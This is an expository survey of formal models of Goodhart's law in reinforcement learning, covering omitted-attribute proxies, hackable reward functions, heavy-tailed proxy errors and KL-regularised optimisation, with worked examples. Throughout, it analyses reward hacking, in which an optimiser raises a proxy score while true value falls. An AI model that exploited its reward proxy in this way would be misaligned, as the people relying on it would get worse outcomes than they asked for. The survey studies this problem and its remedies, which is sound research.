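# Formal models of Goodhart's law in AI and reinforcement learning

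## What a formal model of Goodhart's law must specify

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people base decisions on it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had targeted the money-supply statistics that best tracked national income, and those relationships had then broken down. Goodhart said that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which he called a "humorous, throwaway line" in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about audit in British universities.

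The law matters in artificial intelligence because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it, but the reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same use of stand-ins in training current language models, where human ratings, evaluations by other models and automatic checks such as unit tests represent qualities that nobody can score directly.

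Strathern's sentence is too loose to test. Suppose a company pays its support staff by the number of complaints they close, and customer satisfaction climbs from 60 to 75 and then slips to 70. A believer in the law can point to the slip and a sceptic to the overall gain of ten points, and the sentence gives no way to decide between them. If satisfaction never slips, the believer can still reply that the incentive has not yet been strong enough. The sentence is also about the measure, whereas the designer cares about the thing measured, and a flawed measure can still produce good results. For example, an entrance exam may fail to separate the best applicants from the very good ones but still keep out everyone weak.

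*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between proxy and target in past data does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy value also has the highest target value. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) informally distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect, but a list of mechanisms is not enough to predict when harm occurs or how large it is. To predict these, a model must specify what the true value is, how the proxy differs from it, what counts as optimisation pressure, and what baseline to measure the loss against.

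### The four choices

The true value is what the designer actually wants, expressed as a number. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) defines it as a utility function of L attributes of the world, where more of any attribute is always better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) use a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a true score to each candidate in a large pool, so a candidate drawn at random has a random true value. The candidates might be research papers, strategic plans or settings of a neural network. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a similar setting, in which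 the candidates are a language model's outputs.

The models also differ in how the proxy goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let it depend on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, so that it is right about the attributes it includes and omits the rest. Skalse and colleagues let the proxy be any second reward function. Karwowski and colleagues do too, but they measure the distance between the two functions as an angle, where zero means that both rank all policies alike. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang, as for Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is the true value plus a random error, called the discrepancy. Independence between that error and the true value is a separate assumption, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens without it.

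A formal model of Goodhart's law seems to need some restriction on the proxy. If a system is trained on the exact negative of the true reward, performance collapses, but this is hardly an example of Goodhart's law, because the proxy was never a good measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore requires the proxy and true reward to be positively correlated across the states and actions that a base policy visits, where the base policy is the behaviour in place before optimisation. Average vehicle speed meets this requirement as a proxy for short commutes, since the two go together in ordinary human driving. The proxy and true reward can still disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

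Optimisation pressure has the widest range of meanings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure it by elapsed time, with a robot that improves the proxy indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the top fraction of candidates by proxy score, say the top 1%, and raise the pressure by shrinking the fraction. Karwowski and colleagues use regularisation, a term in the training objective that limits optimisation. In one of their two methods, this term is a bonus for acting randomly, with weight α, and they define the pressure as e^(−α), which approaches 1 as α approaches 0. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), lower pressure corresponds to tighter constraints on what the agent can do. These scales are not interchangeable, because picking the best of a hundred candidates can only return something already in the pool, while a robot that optimises indefinitely may reach states that no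 pool of ordinary candidates would include.

The baseline may be the state of the world before the robot starts (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell), the average candidate (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) or the base policy (Kwa and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses the contemporary level of performance. Karwowski and colleagues measure from the best true reward reached at any pressure, and their "normalised drop height" is the distance from there down to the true reward at full pressure. By that standard the support staff in the example have lost five points, even though they have gained ten since the start.

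### Three grades of loss

It helps to have separate names for a fall in the true value from its peak and a fall below its starting point. In the invented figures below, the proxy rises steadily, and the three lower rows show three ways the true value could change, each with a baseline of 10.

| Optimisation pressure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
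| Grade 1: falls from its peak, stays above the baseline | 10 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Grade 2: returns to the baseline | 10 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Grade 3: falls below the baseline | 10 | 14 | 17 | 9 | −5 | −40 |

With a grade 1 loss, the designer should have stopped earlier but is still better off for having optimised. With a grade 2 loss, optimising has produced no net gain. Only a grade 3 loss leaves the designer worse off than if they had never started, and the true value may then fall without limit. Whether it can depends partly on how the modeller defined it, since a true value confined between 0 and 1 cannot fall below 0. A grade 3 loss does not require the initial rise to 17. A series of 10, 8, 5 also qualifies, although Karwowski and colleagues reserve the word "Goodharting" for a rise followed by a fall.

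The published labels do not match these grades or one another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected candidates drops to about zero, so that further selection is useless but harmless. This is not a loss under any of the three grades. Their "strong" law is a negative correlation, where further selection does damage, and their "infinite" law is a true value that falls forever. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" for a true value that falls to its minimum and "weak" for any true value that stays below its maximum. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a return to the baseline, which is milder than Majka and El-Mhamdi's "strong" version. The grade 2 row above would be strong for El-Mhamdi and Hoang, weak for Majka and El-Mhamdi (provided 10 is not the lowest possible value), and catastrophic for Kwa and colleagues.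 Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it as reward hacking, because their definition requires the true reward to be worse than the base policy's.

### What can happen and what must

A proof may show that some way of raising the proxy lowers the true value, or that every way of raising it far enough does. These results are easy to confuse because both are called Goodhart's law.

Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving a proxy can ever worsen the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if moving from some policy to another would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. They assume nothing about the path that training takes through the space of policies because, they argue, optimisation in modern reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are erratic. The test is therefore strict, and a pair of functions can fail it even when maximising the proxy would improve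 the true reward. Suppose three policies have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 5, 4 and 9. Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the true value by one, so the functions are hackable, but an optimiser that starts at the first policy and ends at the third raises the true value by four.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what must happen in every optimisation sequence, meaning any feasible course of events that eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. They treat the robot as a black box that improves the proxy in ways the human cannot foresee, so a result about every sequence applies whichever route the robot takes. In the three-policy example, such a "must" claim would be false.

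Refuting a "can" claim also establishes more than refuting a "must" claim. It provides a safety guarantee that no gain in the proxy, by any route, ever reduces true value. Refuting a "must" claim shows only that at least one route avoids the harm, and the optimiser may not take it. Probabilistic models fall somewhere in between, since their claims are usually about averages. The average true value of the selected candidates can fall even when one of them is excellent.

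### Policies, returns and visit counts

Reinforcement learning theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a probability distribution for the starting state, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at time t multiplied by γᵗ, and J(π) is the policy's expected discounted return.

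The visit count η(s, a), also known as the occupancy measure, is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ. (Laidlaw and colleagues multiply by 1 − γ so that the counts add up to 1.) Expected return is then reward times count, summed over all states and actions:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a)

One can total a shopping bill by adding the prices in the order the items were scanned, or by multiplying each price by the number bought and adding the results. Both methods give the same total.

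In a simple example, an agent moves between two rooms, Left and Right. It starts in Left and can stay or switch at each step, and the discount factor γ is ½. The reward is 1 for staying in Left, 3 for staying in Right and 0 for switching. A policy that always stays in Left has a discounted count of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 for that action, so its return is 2 × 1 = 2. A policy that switches immediately and then stays in Right has a discounted count of 1 for switching and ½ + ¼ + … = 1 for staying in Right, so its return is 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.

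Averaging the two sets of counts gives 1 for staying in Left, ½ for switching, and ½ for staying in Right. The return is then 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, because return is a linear function of visit counts. It is not linear in the action probabilities. The policy with the averaged counts stays in Left with probability ⅔ at each step, while averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that stays with probability ½ and has a return of about 2.67.

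The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function, so a proxy and a true reward apply different weights to the same counts. Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 2 for staying in Left and 1 for staying in Right. The policy that never leaves Left then has a return of 4 and the one that crosses over has a return of 1, the reverse of the true order. Karwowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. The count vectors that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward function defines a direction in that space, and optimising it means going as far as possible in that direction within the polytope.

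### Tails and KL divergence

If the proxy is the true value plus a random error, a very high proxy score can come from a very high true value or a very large error. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. All other distributions, including the exponential, are light-tailed.

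A standard normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law in which P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 is heavy-tailed. Their standard deviations are similar (1 and about 0.87), but a draw exceeds 10 roughly once in 10²³ tries under the normal distribution and once in a thousand under the power law. Draws above 10 average about 10.1 for the normal distribution and 15 for the power law.

Strictly speaking, a quantity with a maximum value cannot have a heavy tail. A language model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many possible outputs, so the error on them has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

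KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far a distribution P has moved from a reference distribution Q, by averaging under P the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, engineers fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the policy π to maximise its expected proxy reward minus β · D(π‖π₀). Here π₀ is the base policy, D(π‖π₀) is a divergence that is zero when the two policies' distributions are the same, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π₀. Lowering β raises the optimisation pressure.

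## Proofs without probabilities: omitted attributes and reversed rankings

### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains no randomness, and its proxy covers only J of the L attributes that the human values. A state of the world is a list s = (s₁, …, s_L) with one number for each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute i also has a minimum value bᵢ. True utility U and the proxy are continuous and rise with every attribute they depend on. The robot may take any continuous path through feasible states that eventually brings the proxy to its upper limit, which may be infinite.

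They prove in Theorem 1 that if the state settles, every omitted attribute settles at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This need not hurt the human, who also values the attributes in the proxy. Whether it does depends on how much of one attribute the robot gives up for each unit it gains of another.

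In their main example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers can measure revenue easily, engagement and diversity only at some cost, and well-being barely at all. They choose revenue plus engagement as the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the system starts from a chronological feed with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. One path the robot could take is this:

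| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

In the first step, the proxy gains 4 and the omitted attributes lose only about 1.2. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 and the omitted attributes lose 2. True utility finishes about 1.9 below its starting point, a grade 3 loss. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, since using the sum of any two as the proxy leads to the same final total of 14.1.

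### When the harm is unavoidable

Theorem 2 generalises the example. It links a condition on utility and cost to a prediction about every incomplete proxy:

- **Condition:** for every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- **Prediction:** for every incomplete proxy, every u and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that, if bₖ < B, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

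Each implies the other. A compact set includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity. Here, compactness means that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or pushes utility below u. The condition does not involve the floors, which enter only through the threshold B.

Compactness leads to harm because, for a given utility level u, it guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, provided the floor leaves room. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility is below u. Every state with a still higher score also has utility below u, and the robot eventually reaches those states whichever route it takes.

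Whether the human ends up worse off, and by how much, depends on the floor. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The starting point is (2, 2), with a utility of 4. If y cannot go below 0, the robot finishes at about (4.25, 0), and the human is slightly better off. With a floor of −1 the final utility is about 3.3, and with a floor of −10 it is about −5.7. The loss is finite for any given set of floors and grows without limit only as the floors drop, which qualifies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's statement that optimisation leaves the human "arbitrarily worse off". A floor can also protect the designer in the recommender example, where a proxy that adds up three of the four attributes ends at (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0), with a utility of 17.3, above the starting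 value of 16.

The condition fails if utility and cost are both plain sums. Suppose the constraint limits the sum of the recommender's four attributes to 16, instead of limiting the sum of their squares. Moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (8, 8, 0, 0) then leaves utility at 16. With a floor of −100, the robot would finish at (108, 108, −100, −100), and utility would still be 16. The set of feasible states with a utility of at least 16 is unbounded, so it is not compact. The trade-off never worsens, so the robot can continue indefinitely without making the human worse off.

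Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure the trade-off by an attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the original recommender, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), which falls from 0.5 when an attribute is at 1 to 0.07 when it is at 7. With plain sums, sensitivity is always 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum.

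When compactness fails, optimising some incomplete proxy does not cause the predicted harm, but optimising others still may. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. Maximising y does no harm. But if the proxy is x, the starting point is (0, 5) and y has a floor of −10, the robot finishes at (15, −10) and utility falls from 10 to −5.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a minimum. If utility cannot fall below zero, then every state that satisfies the resource constraint has a utility of at least zero, and the set of those states is unbounded. Yet optimising a proxy can do damage even when utility has a minimum. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance: some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting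 state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies a grade 3 loss whenever the state settles. The recommender meets the condition if it starts from the second row of the table, with a utility of 18.8, because no feasible state with an attribute at zero has a utility above 17.3. Actual Balance seems closer to what a designer would want to check, since it compares outcomes with the actual starting point and requires only a ranking of states. Like Theorem 2, however, it gives no estimate of how soon the long-run loss arrives.

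Adding the missing attributes to the proxy does not remove the danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute the human values but weigh them differently. They assume that the feasible states are bounded and call a state efficient if raising one attribute means lowering another. If any efficient state has a true value of η or less, then some such proxy brings true value down to η or less. For example, a restaurant agent with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the recommender, a proxy that weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other attributes ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of 10.3. This is worse than the 14.1 reached when two attributes are left out. Cross and colleagues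 prove only that such harmful proxies exist, and do not address how likely training is to produce one.

### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. Both assume compactness, and also that U is concave and C convex, so returns never increase.

One remedy is to freeze the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy is true utility with those values filled in, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The robot must then avoid affecting a set of attributes that may be large and unknown, which the authors admit is difficult. Freezing can also prevent any gain. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of budget, so the robot cannot improve on its starting point with those two frozen.

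The other is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because a robot could gain a tiny amount on the proxy while destroying a huge amount of an omitted attribute before the human can react. The best worst-case strategy is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which changes no attribute more than its proxy score requires. If the human puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, then near the current state every gain by an efficient robot also raises true utility. The human can repeat this step as long as the robot moves slowly relative to the time between updates and the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive. In the recommender, revenue and engagement are the two most sensitive attributes until the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5),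 where the human should stop the robot.

Combining the remedies guarantees convergence to the best feasible state. At each update, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first trade diversity for revenue, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Engagement is then the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and trading well-being for engagement leads to (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20.

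Neth raises the strong objection that this procedure requires the human to measure every attribute at some point and to know how sensitive true utility is to each. Designers use proxies precisely because they cannot do this. Neth suggests instead stopping whenever true utility appears to be falling and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is improving, but it does not guarantee a net gain, because utility may fall from the first step.

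### Hackable reward functions

Skalse and colleagues do without budgets and diminishing returns. Their results apply to any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Given a set of policies, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under either function does not count. The definition is symmetric, so it does not matter which function is the proxy. A pair is never hackable if either function is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return, or if the two functions are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

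Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, or [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 0, 0], which rewards only the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy of [1, 1, 0] is unhackable if the robot's policies are deterministic. To raise this proxy, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward never falls.

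Rounding off differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3).

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. Switching from the first to the second raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to ½ but lowers the expected true reward from 1 to ½. With deterministic policies, the proxy could only rise by at least one whole room, which was enough to make up for the kitchen. With random policies, the rise can be arbitrarily small, so it may not make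 up for that loss.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

Theorem 1 extends this result to every environment. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies sufficiently close to it, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. The set of all stochastic policies is one such set.

The proof relies on return being linear in visit counts. If a policy gives every action some probability in every state, a small step from its visit counts in any direction within the space of achievable counts leads to the counts of another policy. Policies with the same true return as the original lie on a flat surface through it, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. Policies with the same proxy return also lie on a flat surface through that point. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the surrounding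 space into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. If the surfaces coincide but their higher sides are opposite, every gain in proxy return is a loss in true return. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and their higher sides match. Because both returns are linear, they then rank all policies the same way.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a ½ chance of cleaning each room. Its expected reward is then 1 under the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 1.5 under the true reward. Raising the attic's chance to 0.6 and lowering the kitchen's to 0.3 increases the expected proxy reward to 1.1 but reduces the expected true reward to 1.4.

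Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies within ε of the optimum, for any ε > 0, which are the policies a competent learning algorithm should find. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, which favour one action in each state but leave some room for chance. Even among near-optimal policies, a small gain in proxy reward can come with a much larger loss in true reward. Suppose the robot always cleans the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic 99% of the time. If it switches to always cleaning the bedroom and attic but never the kitchen, the proxy rises from 1.99 to 2 while the true reward drops from 2.99 to 2. Both policies are within 0.01 of the best possible proxy score.

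According to the paper's abstract, when every stochastic policy is allowed, a pair of functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. But [2, 2, 2] and [1, 1, 1] are unhackable, because they rank all policies alike, and neither is constant in this sense. The abstract omits the case of equivalent functions, which the theorem correctly includes.

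*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves Theorem 1 differently. Its proof compares the directions in which small changes to the action probabilities raise each return fastest. Unless the two directions always match, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The proof does not assume that return is linear in the quantity that is wrong, so it also applies to an agent that has the correct reward function but a mistaken model of how its environment behaves.

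The result is different for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, for any reward function and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit-count vectors, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the original reward function into its negative. The ranking of policies must change at some point, and because there are finitely many policies, the first change is always a tie between policies that the original ranked differently. The reward function at that point doesn't reverse any of the original rankings.

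*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward function can only agree with the first, reverse its ranking or treat the policies as equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial respectively. Even with this minor correction, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has chosen.

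### Is the definition too strict?

Under this definition, a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, no matter how small the difference or how unlikely the agent is to find either policy. Laidlaw and colleagues, who use a looser definition based on correlation, call this standard "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". Their main concern is its symmetry, because a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward can make a proxy hackable even though optimising the proxy is unlikely to lead to that policy. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

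They reply that a strict definition is a useful starting point, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". This seems right, but it also limits what a designer can learn from Theorem 1. If almost every proxy is hackable, then knowing that a particular proxy is hackable is almost no help in predicting how it will perform.

Skalse and colleagues suggest making the definition more informative by either ignoring reversals smaller than some ε or weighting reversals by the chance that training encounters them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the ε version for errors in an agent's model of its environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. If the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is less than √(ε/δ), the true and modelled returns cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both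 differences greater than ε. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the guarantee holds for horizons shorter than 10 steps.

Another option is to keep the definition but apply it to a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses only two, the policy that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. If the first policy scores higher than the second on the proxy, and the proxy and true reward are unhackable on this set, then the first policy's true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. This rules out a grade 3 loss with the reference policy as the baseline, but true reward can still fall from a higher level reached during optimisation.

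Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm must occur, but only where trade-offs worsen and omitted attributes can fall far enough, while Skalse and colleagues prove that it can occur for almost any pair of reward functions. The recommender with a plain-sum budget shows the difference between the two claims. A wasteful robot could move from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (2, 1, 0, 0), raising the proxy from 2 to 3 but cutting true utility from 16 to 3, so the two measures rank these outcomes in opposite orders. But if the robot goes on to maximise the proxy, it reaches (8, 8, 0, 0), and true utility returns to 16. If the budget limits the squares instead, maximising the proxy always leaves true utility at 14.1.

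## Proofs from probability: extreme errors and missing information

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a case that the preceding proofs don't cover, in which the proxy is right apart from random error. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ the discrepancy, and keep only the candidates with M above a threshold m. In all but one of their theorems, G and ξ are independent, so a candidate's error is unrelated to its quality.

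### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1. A candidate worth 1 passes if its error is at least m − 1, while a candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least m. Selection favours the better candidate by the ratio

P(ξ ≥ m − 1) / P(ξ ≥ m).

What happens to this ratio as the threshold rises depends on the distribution of the error:

| Error distribution | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
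|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, rate λ = 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to x^(−3.5) | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error is less likely than the last, so a head start of 1 matters more as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, an extra unit is equally unlikely at any level, so the ratio stays at e^λ. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so the good candidate has almost no advantage at high thresholds.

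The average true value of the selected candidates follows the same pattern. In the next table, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the baseline is 0.5. The errors are smaller than before. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponential errors have λ = 10, and the power-law errors start at 0.1 and have the same exponent as above.

| Candidates kept | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
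|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.14% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 88,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 31 million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The exponential column illustrates El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 1. Once the threshold passes 1, the average true value stays at 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ however strict the selection becomes. (When they convert λ into a noise-to-signal ratio, they misstate the variance of a uniformly distributed true value, which is 1/12.) The power-law column shows a grade 2 loss, with the average true value peaking near the top 10%.

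If the error is independent of the true value, the selected candidates cannot be worse on average than the whole pool, because a better candidate needs a smaller error to pass and is therefore at least as likely to pass as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang nevertheless call the power-law case "strong", because proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the selected candidates. At a threshold of 2, the selected candidates worth 0 have an average score of 3.33, and those worth 1 have an average score of 2.67. The worse candidates needed larger errors to pass, and a power-law error tends to exceed a higher bar by more.

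El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with heavy-tailed errors, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value in the whole pool. Under this rule, a designer with a correlation of 0.99 should keep at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This seems too cautious. In the power-law example, the correlation is 0.89, so the designer would stop at the top 52%, where the average true value is 0.73. Keeping only the top 10% raises that average to 0.90.

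### True values without an upper limit

If the true value and the error are normal and independent, the average true value of the selected candidates rises without limit as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 2 shows that the correlation between the measure and the true value among those candidates still falls to zero, but very slowly. It stays clearly positive as long as the share of candidates kept is above roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. For ε = 0.2, this threshold is about four in a million.

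When the true value and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail, and by how much. Let the density of the true value fall as x^(−γ) and that of the error as x^(−β). If γ is smaller than β, the true value has the heavier tail and grows in proportion to the threshold m. If the error has the heavier tail but the exponents differ by less than 1, the true value still grows without limit, but more slowly, for example as √m when γ = 4 and β = 3.5. It returns to the baseline only when the gap exceeds 1, as with γ = 7 and β = 3.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 5 gives a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail, but in the proof they check the sign only for gaps above 1, and their formula gives a positive correlation for γ = 4 and β = 3.5.

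Kwa and colleagues find the same boundary in a more general setting. Their Theorem 5 covers independent errors from any subexponential distribution, a class slightly narrower than the heavy-tailed one. The average true value returns to the baseline if the true value's tail is thinner than the error's by a factor of tᵖ for some p above 1. For power laws, this means the exponents differ by more than 1. Their Theorem 6 covers errors whose tails thin out as quickly as a normal distribution's. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit.

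Theorem 5 also settles a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open. They computed the average true value for evenly spread true values and log-normal errors (errors whose logarithm is normal). With an error standard deviation of ¼, the average rose, fell, and then rose to a new high as the selection threshold increased, a pattern they could not prove. Log-normal distributions are subexponential, so the recovery must be temporary. But it lasts far beyond any selection that anyone could carry out, so the theorem's limit has no bearing on realistic selection in this case. At a threshold of 100, the average true value is still about 0.57, and fewer than one candidate in 10⁸⁰ scores that high.

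### When the error depends on the true value

The average true value of the selected candidates can fall below the baseline only if errors are related to quality. In Theorem 6, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where all true values are negative, with an average of −1. Every candidate's error has a mean of zero and the same variance, but worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. For a candidate with true value g, the density exponent is 4 + 1/(1 − g), which falls from 5 for the best candidates towards 4 for the worst. As the threshold rises, selection increasingly favours worse candidates, and the average true value of those selected falls without limit.

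This is a grade 3 loss, but it grows slowly, with the average falling roughly as the square root of ln m. If the error variance is 1 and the threshold is a million, the average is between −3 and −4, and fewer than one candidate in 10¹⁸ passes. The example shows that equal means and variances do not protect the designer, but it does not show that a large loss is likely.

Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence more systematically. In one of their two cases, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true value of the selected candidates then approaches

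(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and no covariance, this is 0.8m, and a covariance of 0.2 reduces it to about 0.73m. In both cases, the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero while the true value keeps growing, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign".

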